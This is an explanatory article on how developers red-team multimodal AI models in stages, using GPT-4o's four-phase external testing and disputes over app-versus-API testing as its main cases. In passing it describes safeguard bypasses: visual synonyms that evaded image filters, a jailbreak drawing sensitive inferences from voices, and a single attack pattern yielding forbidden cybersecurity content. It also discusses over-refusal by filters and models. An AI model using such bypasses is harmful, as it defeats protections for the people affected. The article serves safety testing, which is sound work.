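# Staged external red teaming of multimodal AI models, from internal tools to the full consumer product

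## What is being tested, and by whom

In artificial intelligence, red teaming is structured testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm, so that its developer can fix the faults. The name comes from cybersecurity, where a red team imitates a real attacker to find weak points in an organisation's computers. AI companies use the term more broadly. *What is Red Teaming?*, a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, defines it to include looking for dangerous abilities and threats to infrastructure as well as harmful answers. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic. Under its definition, testers may probe the data and the application around a model as well as the model itself.

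Red teamers also look for faults that appear in ordinary use. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on external assessment, said in a talk summarised in the OpenAI Forum's *Red Teaming AI Systems* (2024) that ordinary requests can produce inaccurate or unwanted results, and that finding these is part of the work. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which reports how the company tested the model it released that year and what safeguards the model has, describes one such fault. On rare occasions, GPT-4o answered in an imitation of the user's own voice without being asked to.

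Multimodal models take in or produce more than one kind of data, such as text, speech, images or video. Developers often have outsiders test these models in stages. Testers start with unfinished versions in an internal tool, whose interface may look nothing like the public product, and later move to the real app. The best documented example is GPT-4o, which went through four phases of external testing between March and June 2024.

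External testers are red teamers whom the developer does not employ. Some are individual experts, and others are academic groups or companies that sell this kind of testing. In 2023 OpenAI advertised for a standing Red Teaming Network and sought people in fields including chemistry, child safety, linguistics and finance. Applicants needed no experience with AI, and members might give as little as five hours a year. OpenAI pays them for their time and usually has them sign non-disclosure agreements. Its own staff normally choose the first areas to test, because they know the model best, and the external testers then narrow or widen the list. Programs also generate many attacks, but OpenAI conceded in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) that the programs tend to repeat known tricks or invent new ones that fail.

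### Benchmarks and capability evaluations

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. It is easy to repeat and makes models easy to compare, but its designers have to know beforehand what they want to measure, and with a new kind of product they often don't. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) recommends human testers when no reliable benchmark exists yet and nobody has enough experience of the system to say what a good one would contain.

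In a third-party capability evaluation, an outside organisation measures how well a model can do something that might be dangerous. For GPT-4o, the research organisation METR ran a simple agent (a program that lets the model act over many steps) on 86 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general computer use, and compared its performance with that of people working under various time limits. METR found no significant gain over GPT-4. OpenAI reports this evaluation separately from the red teaming, which produces particular conversations in which something went wrong rather than a measure of how much the model can do.

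Red teaming and evaluation overlap in practice. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI distinguished red teaming, which stress-tests particular safeguards, from sessions in which experts judge how much a model could really help someone such as a novice attempting something dangerous in biology. Yet it had asked the GPT-4o red teamers to explore the model's capabilities as well as its safeguards. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) counts the strength of safeguards among the things a third-party evaluation may test. One of its examples is a red-teaming exercise by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which found a single attack pattern that got GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden cybersecurity content across all the malicious requests the testers tried. The label on an exercise is therefore a poor guide to its content,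 and it is safer to ask what the testers were given to test and what they were trying to find out.

### One spoken request, from microphone to account

Testers may be given either a model, which is the trained network, or a product, which is the model together with its app, filters, tools, settings and account rules. OpenAI's papers usually call the product the "system". To see how much the two differ, suppose that someone in late 2024 opens Advanced Voice Mode, the ChatGPT app's voice feature, and asks for a bedtime story in the voice of a famous actor.

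GPT-4o takes in audio directly, which was new. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026), the first ChatGPT voice feature used three models in sequence, one to turn speech into text, one to write a reply, and one to read the reply aloud. GPT-4o does all of this in one network and can begin to answer in about a third of a second.

The product makes a transcript anyway for its filters. A moderation classifier, a program that sorts text into allowed and not allowed, checks the transcript of the request. The request for a bedtime story passes, but the product would block the reply at this point if the user had asked for something erotic or violent.

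GPT-4o then composes its answer. OpenAI trained it on example replies in a small set of preset voices, recorded with voice actors, so it will probably tell the story in the preset voice the user has chosen. In case the training fails, a second classifier compares the outgoing voice with that preset as the audio streams, and cuts off the audio if the two don't match. The moderation classifier also checks a transcript of the reply, and a music filter applies if the story includes a lullaby.

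The product's safeguards continue after the call. OpenAI monitors use and can act against accounts that repeatedly break the rules, so someone who spends an evening trying to extract celebrity voices may trigger a safeguard that no single exchange would reveal.

The voice classifier exists because a transcript doesn't record how speech sounds. A perfect transcript of the bedtime story would be the same whether the voice was the preset, the actor's or the user's, so a text filter that catches forbidden words would still miss a fault in the sound.

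GPT-Live, which replaced Advanced Voice Mode as ChatGPT's default voice in July 2026, listens and speaks at the same time and passes harder questions to a separate model, which at launch was GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), checks run on both sides of the conversation as it happens. The product can steer a reply in a safer direction, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message, show sources of help on screen or end the call. A bad answer might come from the voice model, the model behind it, or a check that acted too late, and a tester who has only the app may be unable to tell which.

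### Checkpoints, safeguards and their errors

A checkpoint is a saved version of a model at one point in its training. Testers who start early see several checkpoints, which can differ greatly. In OpenAI's tests, an early version of GPT-4o correctly declined to identify a person from their voice in 83% of cases, and the released version did so in 98%.

That refusal is a model-level safeguard, meaning safe behaviour trained into the model, so it is present wherever the model is used. The check on the outgoing voice is a system-level safeguard. It sits outside the model, so it protects only the access routes that include it. A system-level safeguard can be as simple as a list of blocked keywords.

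A classifier's recall is the share of bad cases it catches, and its precision is the share of its alarms that are right. For conversations in English, OpenAI's voice classifier had a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.96. For example, if the model slipped into the wrong voice in 480 of 980 test conversations, a classifier with these scores would catch all 480. It would also cut off 20 conversations in which the voice was right, so 480 of its 500 alarms would be correct.

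Precision depends heavily on how common the bad cases are. In the imaginary test set, the classifier wrongly stopped 20 of 500 innocent conversations, or 4%. If it made errors at the same rate on 100,000 real calls, only 100 of which contained the fault, it would still catch all 100, but it would also cut off about 4,000 callers who did nothing wrong, and precision would fall below 3%. The numbers are invented, but the effect is general and is one reason a filter with excellent test results can still annoy people in a live product.

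Cutting off those callers is over-refusal, which means refusing or blocking a request that the product should have served. Both filters and models do this. OpenAI wanted GPT-4o not to identify who was speaking but still to recognise famous quotations, so if a stranger recites "four score and seven years ago", the model should name Abraham Lincoln. The released version handled 83% of these legitimate requests correctly, up from 70% for the early version, so in this case training improved both the refusals and the permitted answers.

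### What speech, pictures and live video add

Much of what developers had learned from text carried over to speech. OpenAI converted its existing written safety tests to audio with a speech generator and played them to GPT-4o. The model avoided unsafe answers in 93% of the spoken cases and 95% of the written ones. Speech still needs separate testing because a spoken request can involve more than written words read aloud.

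But attackers can exploit properties of sound that text lacks. OpenAI reported anecdotal signs that GPT-4o behaved less safely when the input had background noise, echoes or poor sound quality. The tests converted from text used clean synthetic speech, so they would have missed this. Attackers can also put part of a request in an image and keep the typed words harmless.

Multimodal models also produce new kinds of output. A cloned voice can help a fraudster in ways that text cannot, and a realistic picture can pass for evidence. Some GPT-4o testers got the model to repeat conspiracy theories aloud and worried that a warm or emphatic delivery would make them more convincing. OpenAI studied persuasion separately, with more than 3,800 participants in the United States, and found that GPT-4o's audio clips shifted political opinions 78% as much as clips made by people. This doesn't settle whether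 the testers were right to worry, since a voice less persuasive than a human's can still do damage at scale, but it does show that a tester's worry can differ from a measured harm.

Live speech and video also differ from text in their timing. A filter can examine a whole written message before anyone reads it, but in live speech the listener hears the start of a sentence before the rest has been produced. People also interrupt, and OpenAI noticed that interruptions, deliberate or accidental, seemed to weaken GPT-4o's safe behaviour. With live video, the scene can change while the model is still answering a question about the previous one. A tester who submits one recording and waits for one reply will encounter very little of this. Live video is still unevenly available. GPT-Live launched without it, and users who wanted it had to go back to the older voice modes.

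### From DALL-E 2 to GPT-4V

OpenAI dates its external red teaming to early 2022, with the image generator DALL-E 2, though it had already made preliminary risk assessments for its text model GPT-3 and its programming model Codex. DALL-E 2's testers found that users could evade filters with what they called visual synonyms, describing something that looks like the blocked thing, such as red liquid instead of blood. The testers got around the defences against sexual images this way, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before release. DALL-E 2 also introduced inpainting, which lets a user replace part of an existing picture, and earlier products offered little guidance on how people would misuse it.

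The effort for GPT-4 was larger. In August 2022 OpenAI began recruiting outside experts, 41 in all, in fields that included nuclear risk, law, education and disinformation. They tested early versions of the model and then versions with safeguards still in development, which was already a form of staging. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) warns that the exercise was not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks.

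Microsoft tested GPT-4 in two stages while building it into its Bing search engine. More than 20 specialists, nearly all from inside the company, first tested the raw model with no added safeguards. More than 50 then tested the Bing Chat application in weekly rounds, with its safeguards in place. The second group started with a list of the risks the first had found, but still found a series of new ones, according to the Frontier Model Forum. This is early evidence that a product needs its own testing even after the underlying model has been tested.

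OpenAI published a system card in 2023 for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The GPT-4o testing built on the earlier work on GPT-4 and GPT-4V. OpenAI found no text or image risks in the new model beyond those it had already described, so speech was the main unknown.

In November 2024, Ahmad and colleagues listed four purposes for OpenAI's external red teaming. The first is to discover new risks, such as GPT-4o's imitation of its users. The second is to stress-test safeguards, as the visual synonyms did for DALL-E. The third is to bring in knowledge that the company lacks, as when scientists judged how well OpenAI's o1 models could write protocols for biology experiments. The fourth is independent assessment, on the theory that people will trust the results more if they don't come only from the company selling the model. This last purpose is the hardest to accept fully, because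 OpenAI chooses the testers, pays them and decides what they may use.

The first two purposes also require different test conditions. Someone looking for unknown risks does well with an early model and few restrictions, since a filter may hide the behaviour they want to find. Someone testing the filter needs it switched on, in something close to the public product.

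## The four phases of the GPT-4o testing

GPT-4o's external testers worked under both kinds of conditions in turn. They started in early March 2024 and finished in late June, and OpenAI divided their work into four phases:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Phase 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | 10 | 30 | 65 | 65 |
| Model version | Early checkpoints | Checkpoints | Checkpoints and candidates | Final candidates |
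| Safeguards | None listed | Early | Improved, still changing | Those of the app, not itemised |
| Inputs | Audio, text | Audio, images, text | Audio, images, text | Audio, video |
| Outputs | Audio, text | Audio, text | Audio, images, text | Audio |
| Conversations | Single-turn | Single-turn and multi-turn | Multi-turn | Multi-turn, in real time |
| Interface | Internal tool | Internal tool | Internal tool | iOS app, with an internal tool for review and tagging |

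A candidate is a checkpoint that the company might release. A single-turn conversation ends after one prompt and one answer, and the tester's next prompt starts a new conversation. In a multi-turn conversation, each answer can depend on what came before.

In phase 1, ten people spoke or typed to early checkpoints, one exchange at a time. OpenAI lists no safeguards for this phase, but the model may still have refused some requests. The version OpenAI calls GPT-4o-early already declined most requests to identify a stranger's voice, though OpenAI doesn't specify which phase used it.

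Phase 2 had three times as many testers as phase 1, and they could show the model images. Some conversations now had several turns, so testers could work up to a forbidden request gradually. By phase 3 there were 65 testers, and the model could generate images as well as view them. OpenAI was changing the safeguards while people attacked them, and it used the results to decide what to change next. In a safety update of 21 May, OpenAI (2024) explained that it had built evaluations from weaknesses in earlier checkpoints and used them to test later ones. An attack that worked in April might fail in June because the company had fixed the fault.

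Phase 4 again had 65 testers, who talked to final model candidates in real time using Advanced Voice Mode in ChatGPT's iOS app. They also assessed what OpenAI calls comparative performance, which presumably means that they compared the candidates with one another.

Each phase up to phase 3 added to what testers could send or receive. Phase 4 removed image output, and OpenAI's list of phase 4 inputs includes neither text nor still images. Phase 4 also added live video, which was missing from the three earlier phases even though GPT-4o could accept video.

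These four phases left some gaps. External testers could try asking aloud for a harmful picture only in the internal tool, never in the app. They first tested live video when the model was nearly finished, which is late to begin testing a new kind of input. OpenAI still had time to act on the results, since it kept live video from the public until December.

### The testers and their task

OpenAI asked the testers to explore what the model could do, to assess risks that earlier models hadn't posed, and to attack the safeguards as the company developed them. It also asked them to pay particular attention to speech.

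Ahmad and colleagues write that OpenAI often gives open-ended instructions to testers looking for new risks. For more structured work, it may choose the subjects, the kind of attacker to imagine and the reporting format beforehand. The GPT-4o assignment called for exploration and for attacks on particular safeguards, so it probably had elements of both. The system card doesn't include the instructions, so it is hard to judge how much freedom testers had in any one phase.

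Testers looked at erotic and violent material, false information, copyright, bias and fraud, and at whether the model would reveal private information or work out where somebody was. They also considered anthropomorphism, which means treating the model as if it were a person. Several subjects, such as identifying people and what OpenAI calls ungrounded inference, mattered mainly because the model could process audio. Ungrounded inference means guessing at things a voice can't reveal, such as how intelligent the speaker is. OpenAI treats an accent differently, as a sensitive trait that a listener might plausibly recognise from the sound.

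OpenAI lists 26 fields of expertise among the testers, including physics, law, child safety, biometrics and steganography (hiding one message inside another). The testers reported these fields themselves, and OpenAI does not break them down by phase. The ten people in phase 1 are unlikely to have covered all 26 in any depth.

Together, the testers spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries. Quartz reported that the testing took place in 45 languages, but the card supports only the claim that the testers could speak them. A language with a single speaker would have received little testing, if any. Still, the range was valuable, because OpenAI's comparison of how GPT-4o responds to different voices used only English speech.

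### Talking in the app, recording in the tool

In phase 4, testers held their conversations in the app, but the conversations were still reviewed and tagged in the internal tool. OpenAI doesn't specify who did this. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the company instructs each red teamer to document their own findings, so the testers probably did at least the first round of review and tagging.

A typical record contains the prompt and the answer, or the whole conversation. The tester adds a category, a rating of the risk (perhaps low, medium or high) and an explanation of the rating. A public app has little reason to offer a way to record these details, because its users don't have to document bad answers for engineers as testers do.

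Suppose a phase 4 tester is cooking with the radio on when the model answers in a strange voice. Afterwards the tester finds the conversation in the internal tool, files it under voice generation, rates it as high risk and adds that the radio was on. The note about the radio may be the most useful part, but the tester has to remember that detail. Stopping to write it down during the call would make the conversation less like ordinary use.

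Speech and video also make it harder to decide what to keep. A transcript wouldn't preserve the strange voice, and a record of a video call needs to show what was on camera when the model spoke. OpenAI doesn't describe what its tool stored. Ahmad and colleagues concede that documentation will have to develop as testers hold longer conversations, use more kinds of data and work with models that call other tools.

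### How many people took part

The four phases had 170 places in total, but OpenAI reports only that it worked with more than 100 external red teamers. The card's acknowledgements name 97 individuals and three organisations, which suggests that the total was not far above 100. Some people therefore very probably took part in more than one phase, but OpenAI doesn't state how many, or in which phases.

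Very different arrangements fit the published figure. The same 65 people may have worked in both phase 3 and phase 4, with 40 others in the first two phases, for a total of 105. Or everyone from the first two phases may have stayed on into phase 3, and phase 4 may have kept 29 of phase 3's 65 people and added 36 new ones, for a total of 101.

If the same 65 people tested both the internal tool and the app, they had more practice by the time they used the app. They might have found faults there that they would also have found in the internal tool with the same experience. If more than half of the phase 4 testers were new, the group had fresh ideas but less experience. Either situation could change the results even if the app itself made no difference.

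OpenAI's launch announcement, *Hello GPT-4o* (2024), reports that the company had worked with more than 70 outside experts by 13 May. Phases 1 and 2 had places for at most 40 people, so some phase 3 testers must already have started, assuming that OpenAI counted the same group both times. Perhaps 30 more people then joined before the end of June. The announcement also promised extended access for red teamers from that day. This looks like a second wave of recruitment, possibly for phase 4, but OpenAI gave no dates for the individual phases, so the newcomers may have joined phase 3 instead.

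### Several releases under one name

By the time the testers finished phase 4, the public had been using GPT-4o for about six weeks. On 13 May OpenAI began releasing it in ChatGPT and through its API, which lets developers build the model into their own software. This version accepted text and images but produced only text. OpenAI planned to add voice for some paying users within weeks.

On 25 June, as phase 4 was ending, OpenAI postponed the voice release by a month. According to Engadget's *OpenAI has delayed its seductive ChatGPT voice assistants*, the company was improving the model's ability to detect and refuse certain content, along with the user experience and the infrastructure. OpenAI did not link the delay to anything the testers had found. Still, the delay suggests that the company was changing the model at the end of phase 4, and perhaps after it. The people who eventually got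 the voice feature may have used a different version from the final candidates that the external testers had tried.

OpenAI announced the voice alpha, a trial release, in a post of 30 July that the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog reproduced. Axios (2024) reported that only a small number of ChatGPT Plus subscribers got it at first, and that OpenAI hoped to reach all subscribers by the autumn. OpenAI had shown the assistant singing in May, but it instructed the model not to sing in the alpha.

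The alpha also lacked the live video that phase 4 testers had used. Video reached the public app on 12 December, more than five months after phase 4 ended. The software developer Simon Willison (2024), who got it the next morning, showed ChatGPT his chickens, named each one, and found that it could identify them later in the conversation. Ahmad and colleagues caution that red teaming describes a system at one point in time, and that its findings may no longer apply after an update. A result from June is therefore weak evidence about a video feature released in December, unless the developer repeats the test.

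External testing of GPT-4o through the API followed a separate timetable and was still under way when OpenAI published the system card on 8 August. Developers got live speech on 1 October, when OpenAI released the Realtime API as a public beta. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Realtime API* (2024), members of the company's external red teaming network tested it before launch and found no high-risk gaps that existing safeguards didn't cover. This is plausible, since the Realtime API used the same version of GPT-4o and the same audio safeguards as Advanced Voice Mode. But OpenAI didn't report how many people took part or what they tried, so outsiders can't judge how thorough the testing was.

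The term "deployed" is therefore ambiguous. OpenAI compares GPT-4o-early with GPT-4o-deployed, but when it published the comparisons, the new voice feature had reached only the alpha group. The name GPT-4o is also ambiguous, because two versions were in service at once for different audiences. In an appendix to the web edition of the card, OpenAI compares the Voice Mode model with the GPT-4o that was then answering typed messages.

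The word "launch" is also ambiguous. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a disclosure under an international reporting scheme for AI developers, states that the company worked with more than 100 external testers before launching GPT-4o. That is accurate if the launch was the voice alpha. At the text launch, the published count was only "70+", and testing continued for another six weeks. METR and Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, also made their assessments after the text release. The sequence is defensible for speech, because OpenAI held back the voice feature until the four phases were over, but it released the text version before all four were complete.

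### Why the phases are hard to compare

OpenAI changed several things at each new phase, so we can't tell from the four phases whether testers found faults in the app that they would have missed in the internal tool.

Between phases 1 and 2, the company tripled the number of testers, moved to new checkpoints, introduced safeguards, and added image input and longer conversations. Between phases 2 and 3, it more than doubled the number of testers, improved the safeguards, and added image output. Testers used the internal tool in all three phases, so neither comparison provides evidence about the app. The interface changed in phase 4, but so did the model version, the kinds of data, the pace of conversation, and perhaps the testers. Because several things changed together, the results alone can't show which of them mattered, a problem statisticians call confounding.

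Even a change in the number of testers can make an old fault look new. OpenAI published no conversation counts, so suppose for illustration that each tester holds 20 conversations and that a fault appears in one of every 500. Ten testers would hold 200 conversations, and the chance that at least one of them meets the fault would be 1 − (499/500)^200, or about 33%. With 65 testers and 1,300 conversations, the chance would be about 93%. A fault first found in phase 3 might therefore look like a consequence of image output when it had been in the model since March.

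Two changes can also cancel each other out. Live conversation might double the rate of bad answers while new safeguards stop half of them. Testers would then see the same rate as before and might conclude that live conversation made no difference.

Separating these effects would require the number of conversations and faults in each phase, and the card gives neither. It also rarely links the testers' findings to a phase. One exception is an audio clip in the web edition, which OpenAI labels as coming from the red teaming of GPT-4o-early. In the clip, a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) leads the model to attribute a sensitive trait to a speaker.

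OpenAI could in principle have made a cleaner comparison by dividing the 65 testers at random between the app and the internal tool, with the same final candidate, instructions and number of hours. The two groups could have swapped halfway through so that a few unusually good testers in one group wouldn't distort the result. If the same filters ran in both places, any remaining difference would come from the interface and how people used it. Running the filters only in the app would instead measure the effect of the whole product.

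That experiment would have used up testers' time on an old interface while the company was trying to finish a new one. Fixing faults as they appeared and giving everyone the latest version made more sense for getting a voice feature ready.

No experiment is needed to conclude that the early phases would miss some faults, because they lacked the conditions in which those faults occur. A single-turn test can't show that a model becomes less careful over a long conversation. Testers in phases 1 to 3 also couldn't have found a fault that occurs only when the scene in front of a live camera changes.

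## Why testers move from an internal tool to the consumer app

A developer that brings in outside testers has to choose which version of the model they will use and which interface they will use it through. These choices are separate, since an early checkpoint can run behind a polished chat window and a finished model behind a bare API. Ahmad and colleagues compare four degrees of finish: a model without safeguards, a model with some of them, a model with both model-level and system-level safeguards, and a product already in public use. They discuss interfaces separately. Together, the two lists give a developer five main options:

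| Access | What testers can do | What is easy to record | What it is good for | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint, no safeguards | Ask for almost anything and usually get an attempt at an answer | Prompts, answers and the exact checkpoint | Estimating the harm possible if every safeguard failed | Refusals, filters, and abilities that later training brings out |
| Later checkpoint, some safeguards | Attack refusals and early filters | Which attacks work on which version | Deciding which safeguards need more work | Unfinished filters and account rules |
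| API | Run scripts with thousands of prompts | Everything sent and received, with the settings | Counting how often a known fault occurs | The app's own instructions, screens and defaults |
| Data-labelling interface | Compare answers side by side and fill in set questions | Ratings in a fixed format | Comparing versions on a known problem | Faults that nobody wrote a question about |
| Finished app | Talk, interrupt and point a camera as a customer would | Whatever the tester notices, unless another tool keeps more | Finding out what users will meet | Which part of the product caused a fault |

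### Starting early

If a finished model refuses to tell a chemist how to make a nerve agent, the chemist can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or was only trained to decline. The difference matters once someone finds a jailbreak. A checkpoint without safeguards will usually attempt an answer, so the chemist can judge how much the model could help someone make the agent if its safeguards failed. The developer can then decide how strong those safeguards need to be.

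Finding faults early also leaves time for more thorough fixes. After its initial training, a model goes through post-training, in which the developer teaches it to be useful and to refuse certain requests. If testers find a fault before post-training ends, the developer can change the training to address it. A developer that discovered the same fault a week before release would probably have to rely on a filter or postpone the launch.

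But testing a bare checkpoint can make a model look less dangerous than it will become. Ahmad and colleagues warn that models without post-training are harder to use and generally don't show the full extent of what is possible. The chemist may get a muddled answer in March and a clear one in June, because by then the model is better at following instructions. An early estimate of the risk is therefore provisional. Keeping a bare checkpoint running for testers also takes engineering time, and the company may have no other reason to do it.

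A later checkpoint with some safeguards lets testers attack the refusals while the developer can still retrain the model. Findings from either kind of checkpoint go out of date, though. OpenAI reports that GPT-4o-early responded properly to 60% of requests to infer things about a speaker, and the released version to 84%. On 100 such requests, the early version would fail 40 times and the released version 16 times, so at least 24 of the original failures would be gone by release. Reports of those failures may well have helped OpenAI fix them, but the same reports would mislead anyone who took them as a description of the released product.

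Early access also carries a risk of leaks. An outsider who tests an unannounced model knows about a future product and may know a working attack on it. Ahmad and colleagues treat unpublished jailbreaks as an information hazard, meaning knowledge that could help someone do harm, and recommend strict access rules and careful disclosure. They also worry that early access gives testers with their own research or business interests a head start on everyone else. OpenAI gave no reason for starting the GPT-4o testing with only ten people, but a small group makes both the risk of leaks and the head start easier to manage.

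### Scripts and rating forms

An API suits testers who already know what they are looking for. A script can send the same question a thousand times, or a thousand versions of it, and save every answer. This is the most efficient way to learn whether a fault occurs in one conversation in ten or one in ten thousand. But using an API requires some programming, which a specialist in child safety or election law may not know.

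Data-labelling interfaces need less technical skill but give testers less freedom. Ahmad and colleagues describe one that shows several answers at once, alongside questions the developer wrote beforehand. They say this kind of tool directs people to particular tasks, while a chat window like ChatGPT's encourages exploration. The side-by-side format also works better for text than for speech, because a tester can glance over four written answers but has to listen to four spoken ones in turn.

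Both interfaces tend to break testing into separate prompts and answers, so they are poor places to test account monitoring. A script that sends 500 unrelated requests may never trigger the monitoring.

### What the app adds

The gap between controlled tests and ordinary use is especially wide for speech. The synthetic speech in OpenAI's tests lacked background noise and may not capture differences in intonation and emotional tone, or people talking over one another. The company's automatic scoring normally used only the words of GPT-4o's reply, except in tests such as those for voice cloning. The speech generator could also garble a question, and the resulting error might be counted against the model. Someone who uses the app in a busy kitchen tests it with real noise and interruptions without having to design them.

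The app also has its own defaults, which may include hidden instructions to the model, web search, and a preference for short spoken replies. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how much the route to a model can matter in *Not the Same Protector*. They wrote a distressed account of about 120 words from the point of view of someone hurt in a quarrel, and had ten people record it. They presented it to versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok through voice APIs, voice apps and text apps, 30 times per model by each route.

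All 120 API responses advised the user to get medical care, as did every response from the text apps. Only 81 of 120 voice app responses did, and Grok's voice app gave the advice in just 10 of 30 runs. In 49 responses, the voice apps also asked whether the user was safe or hurt, which the APIs never did. A tester who used only the APIs would have missed both differences.

Shorter replies don't fully explain the loss. Gemini's typical reply was 45 words through the API and 44 in the voice app, but the number of responses with medical advice still fell from 30 to 25. The apps and APIs ran different model versions, which might explain some of the loss. Claude's API couldn't accept audio, so it received a transcript with measurements of the speaker's voice. The experiment also used only one story. It can't separate the effect of the app from the effect of the model inside it, but people who use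 the app get both.

*Challenges of Auditing* (2026) compared answers to health questions from ChatGPT and the corresponding APIs, and found the largest and most consistent differences in readability, formatting and how the answers engaged the user. For a patient deciding what to do next, an answer that is hard to follow may be nearly as bad as a wrong one, even though such differences can seem cosmetic to an engineer.

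The most realistic option in the white paper's comparison is testing a product already in public use, but users then encounter its faults at the same time as the testers. Phase 4 of the GPT-4o testing largely avoided this by giving testers the app's voice mode before the public had it. However, it probably couldn't reproduce everything about public use. Testers are supposed to break the rules, so the developer presumably has to relax the penalties, such as suspension, that would stop a customer who kept breaking them.

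### Late, slow and hard to repeat

Testers can't use the consumer app until it exists, and by then the model is nearly finished. A serious fault found that late may force the developer to choose between a quick patch and a missed launch date.

The work is also slow. For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their websites and their APIs. They limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours on the websites, partly to avoid looking like a bot. At that pace, one pass through the 28,659 questions in their six general benchmarks would have taken about 24 days. They used a selection of 858 instead.

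Outside researchers also have trouble repeating a test in an app, because the product may change without notice. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes even a model with a fixed name as a moving target. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far chatbots endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast scored about 75 through the API and 72 on the web. In a later round, the API score was still 75, but the web score had dropped to almost zero under the same model name.

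Live speech tests would be hard to repeat even if the company stopped changing the product. A tester who interrupts the model halfway through a word can't repeat the test exactly, because the model will probably word its reply differently the next time.

When something goes wrong, the app may not show the cause. If a spoken answer stops mid-sentence, for example, the model may have stopped generating, a classifier may have cut it off, or the phone may have lost its connection. To find out which, an engineer would want to rerun the conversation with one part switched off at a time, but the app doesn't allow that.

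Outsiders can try to reproduce the app's behaviour through the API. Wang and colleagues tried this by adding publicly circulating copies of the companies' hidden instructions and varying the settings for randomness and reasoning. These changes sometimes affected the results but didn't reliably close the gap between the website and the API. The researchers also couldn't be certain that both used the same checkpoint.

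A developer running its own tests has a much easier time, because it knows which checkpoint the app is using and can keep logs. This is the main reason to pair the app with an internal tagging tool, as OpenAI did in phase 4. The app produces a realistic conversation, and the tool can link it to a model version, a record of which filters acted, and a category that all 65 testers use the same way. Without the filter record, a tag such as "stopped unexpectedly" would be of limited use to an engineer.

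Engineers can also use a saved recording to resend the user's messages to the model, with and without the filters. This works well for a fault in the first reply but less well for later faults, because the user's recorded messages may respond to things the model didn't say this time.

### The dispute over voting questions

The choice of interface became a public argument shortly before the American midterm elections of November 2026. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported that a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), was testing seven chatbots on questions that voters ask. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Claude once gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district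 that were later than the real ones, so a voter who trusted it could have registered too late.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that IFPG had done part of its research through an API, where some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had separately compared Claude's answers through the API and the web interface and found similar results.

Anthropic's objection appears reasonable. *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) describes several protections that belong to the Claude.ai website or depend on its settings. The model receives hidden instructions to be politically neutral, and a banner directs people with voting questions to TurboVote, a nonpartisan information service. When web search is on, the model can look up current information, and in Anthropic's tests two Claude models did so for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms.

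Of these protections, neutrality would do little for the Michigan answer, which gave a wrong registration deadline. Search could correct the date if the model found the right page and read it properly. The banner would leave the wrong date in place but put a better source next to it, and a tester who copied only the chatbot's words from the website would not record the banner. The same problem arises with ChatGPT, since OpenAI promises in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) to display voting information from an outside partner when people ask about voting.

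IFPG's reply is still stronger, because Anthropic raised a possibility and IFPG reported checking it. But the comparison was internal, and "comparable" could describe error rates that differ substantially. Suppose Claude's true error rate was 33% through the API and 20% on the web, and IFPG asked 50 questions each way. An ordinary significance test would detect that difference only about a third of the time. Even if the error rates are equal, the errors can differ, and the Grok results show that two routes can agree in one month and diverge later.

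If IFPG reached some chatbots through APIs and others through their public websites, part of the difference between them may come from the method of access. Publishing answers from both methods, collected on the same day with the search settings stated, would largely settle the question. Until someone does that, the finding that Claude gave voters wrong information is more secure than Claude's place in the ranking.

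Companies had made the same objection two years earlier. In January 2024, a group that included the news outlet Proof News tested five models through their APIs, and experts judged half the answers inaccurate. Meta protested that its Llama 2 was a model for developers. It told CBS News, in *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says*, that its public product, Meta AI, mostly directed people who asked the same questions to election authorities. In the Los Angeles Times article *AI doesn't have all the answers* (2024), the testers accepted that the API and the public product could give different answers, but noted that other companies' public chatbots also used Llama 2. An API test can therefore be relevant to people who use those chatbots even if it doesn't show how the developer's own app behaves.

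Proof News then put six of the questions to the consumer versions of four chatbots. Its follow-up, *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*, found that Meta AI and Google's Gemini now gave safe stock replies that referred people elsewhere. ChatGPT and Claude gave some better answers than their APIs had, but never linked to the voting sites their makers had promised. The companies were therefore right that the interface could matter, although OpenAI and Anthropic had overstated what their apps would do. The interface may not explain all of the improvement, because the second test took place weeks later and the companies had already seen the questions.

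The argument has since come up outside elections. When a campaign group reported in 2025 that GPT-5 had given harmful answers to 63 of 120 prompts, OpenAI responded that the group had used the API instead of ChatGPT, which had more protections, according to Futurism. The app doesn't always give better answers than the API, though this kind of reply assumes it does. Wang and colleagues found that the APIs scored 3.4 percentage points higher than the websites on average, across tests of general ability, social bias and other weaknesses. But they had switched off web search in ChatGPT and Claude, so their result is little evidence of how well the apps answer questions about registration deadlines.

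*Challenges of Auditing* proposes that regulators require companies to offer researchers an API that handles requests the same way as the consumer product. Testers could then run thousands of questions with the app's real instructions and filters in place. For a text chatbot, this would remove much of the trade-off between scale and realism. Testers of a voice app would still need to use a phone, because an API can't reproduce the effects of the microphone or the room.

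## How the product's safeguards change what testers can find

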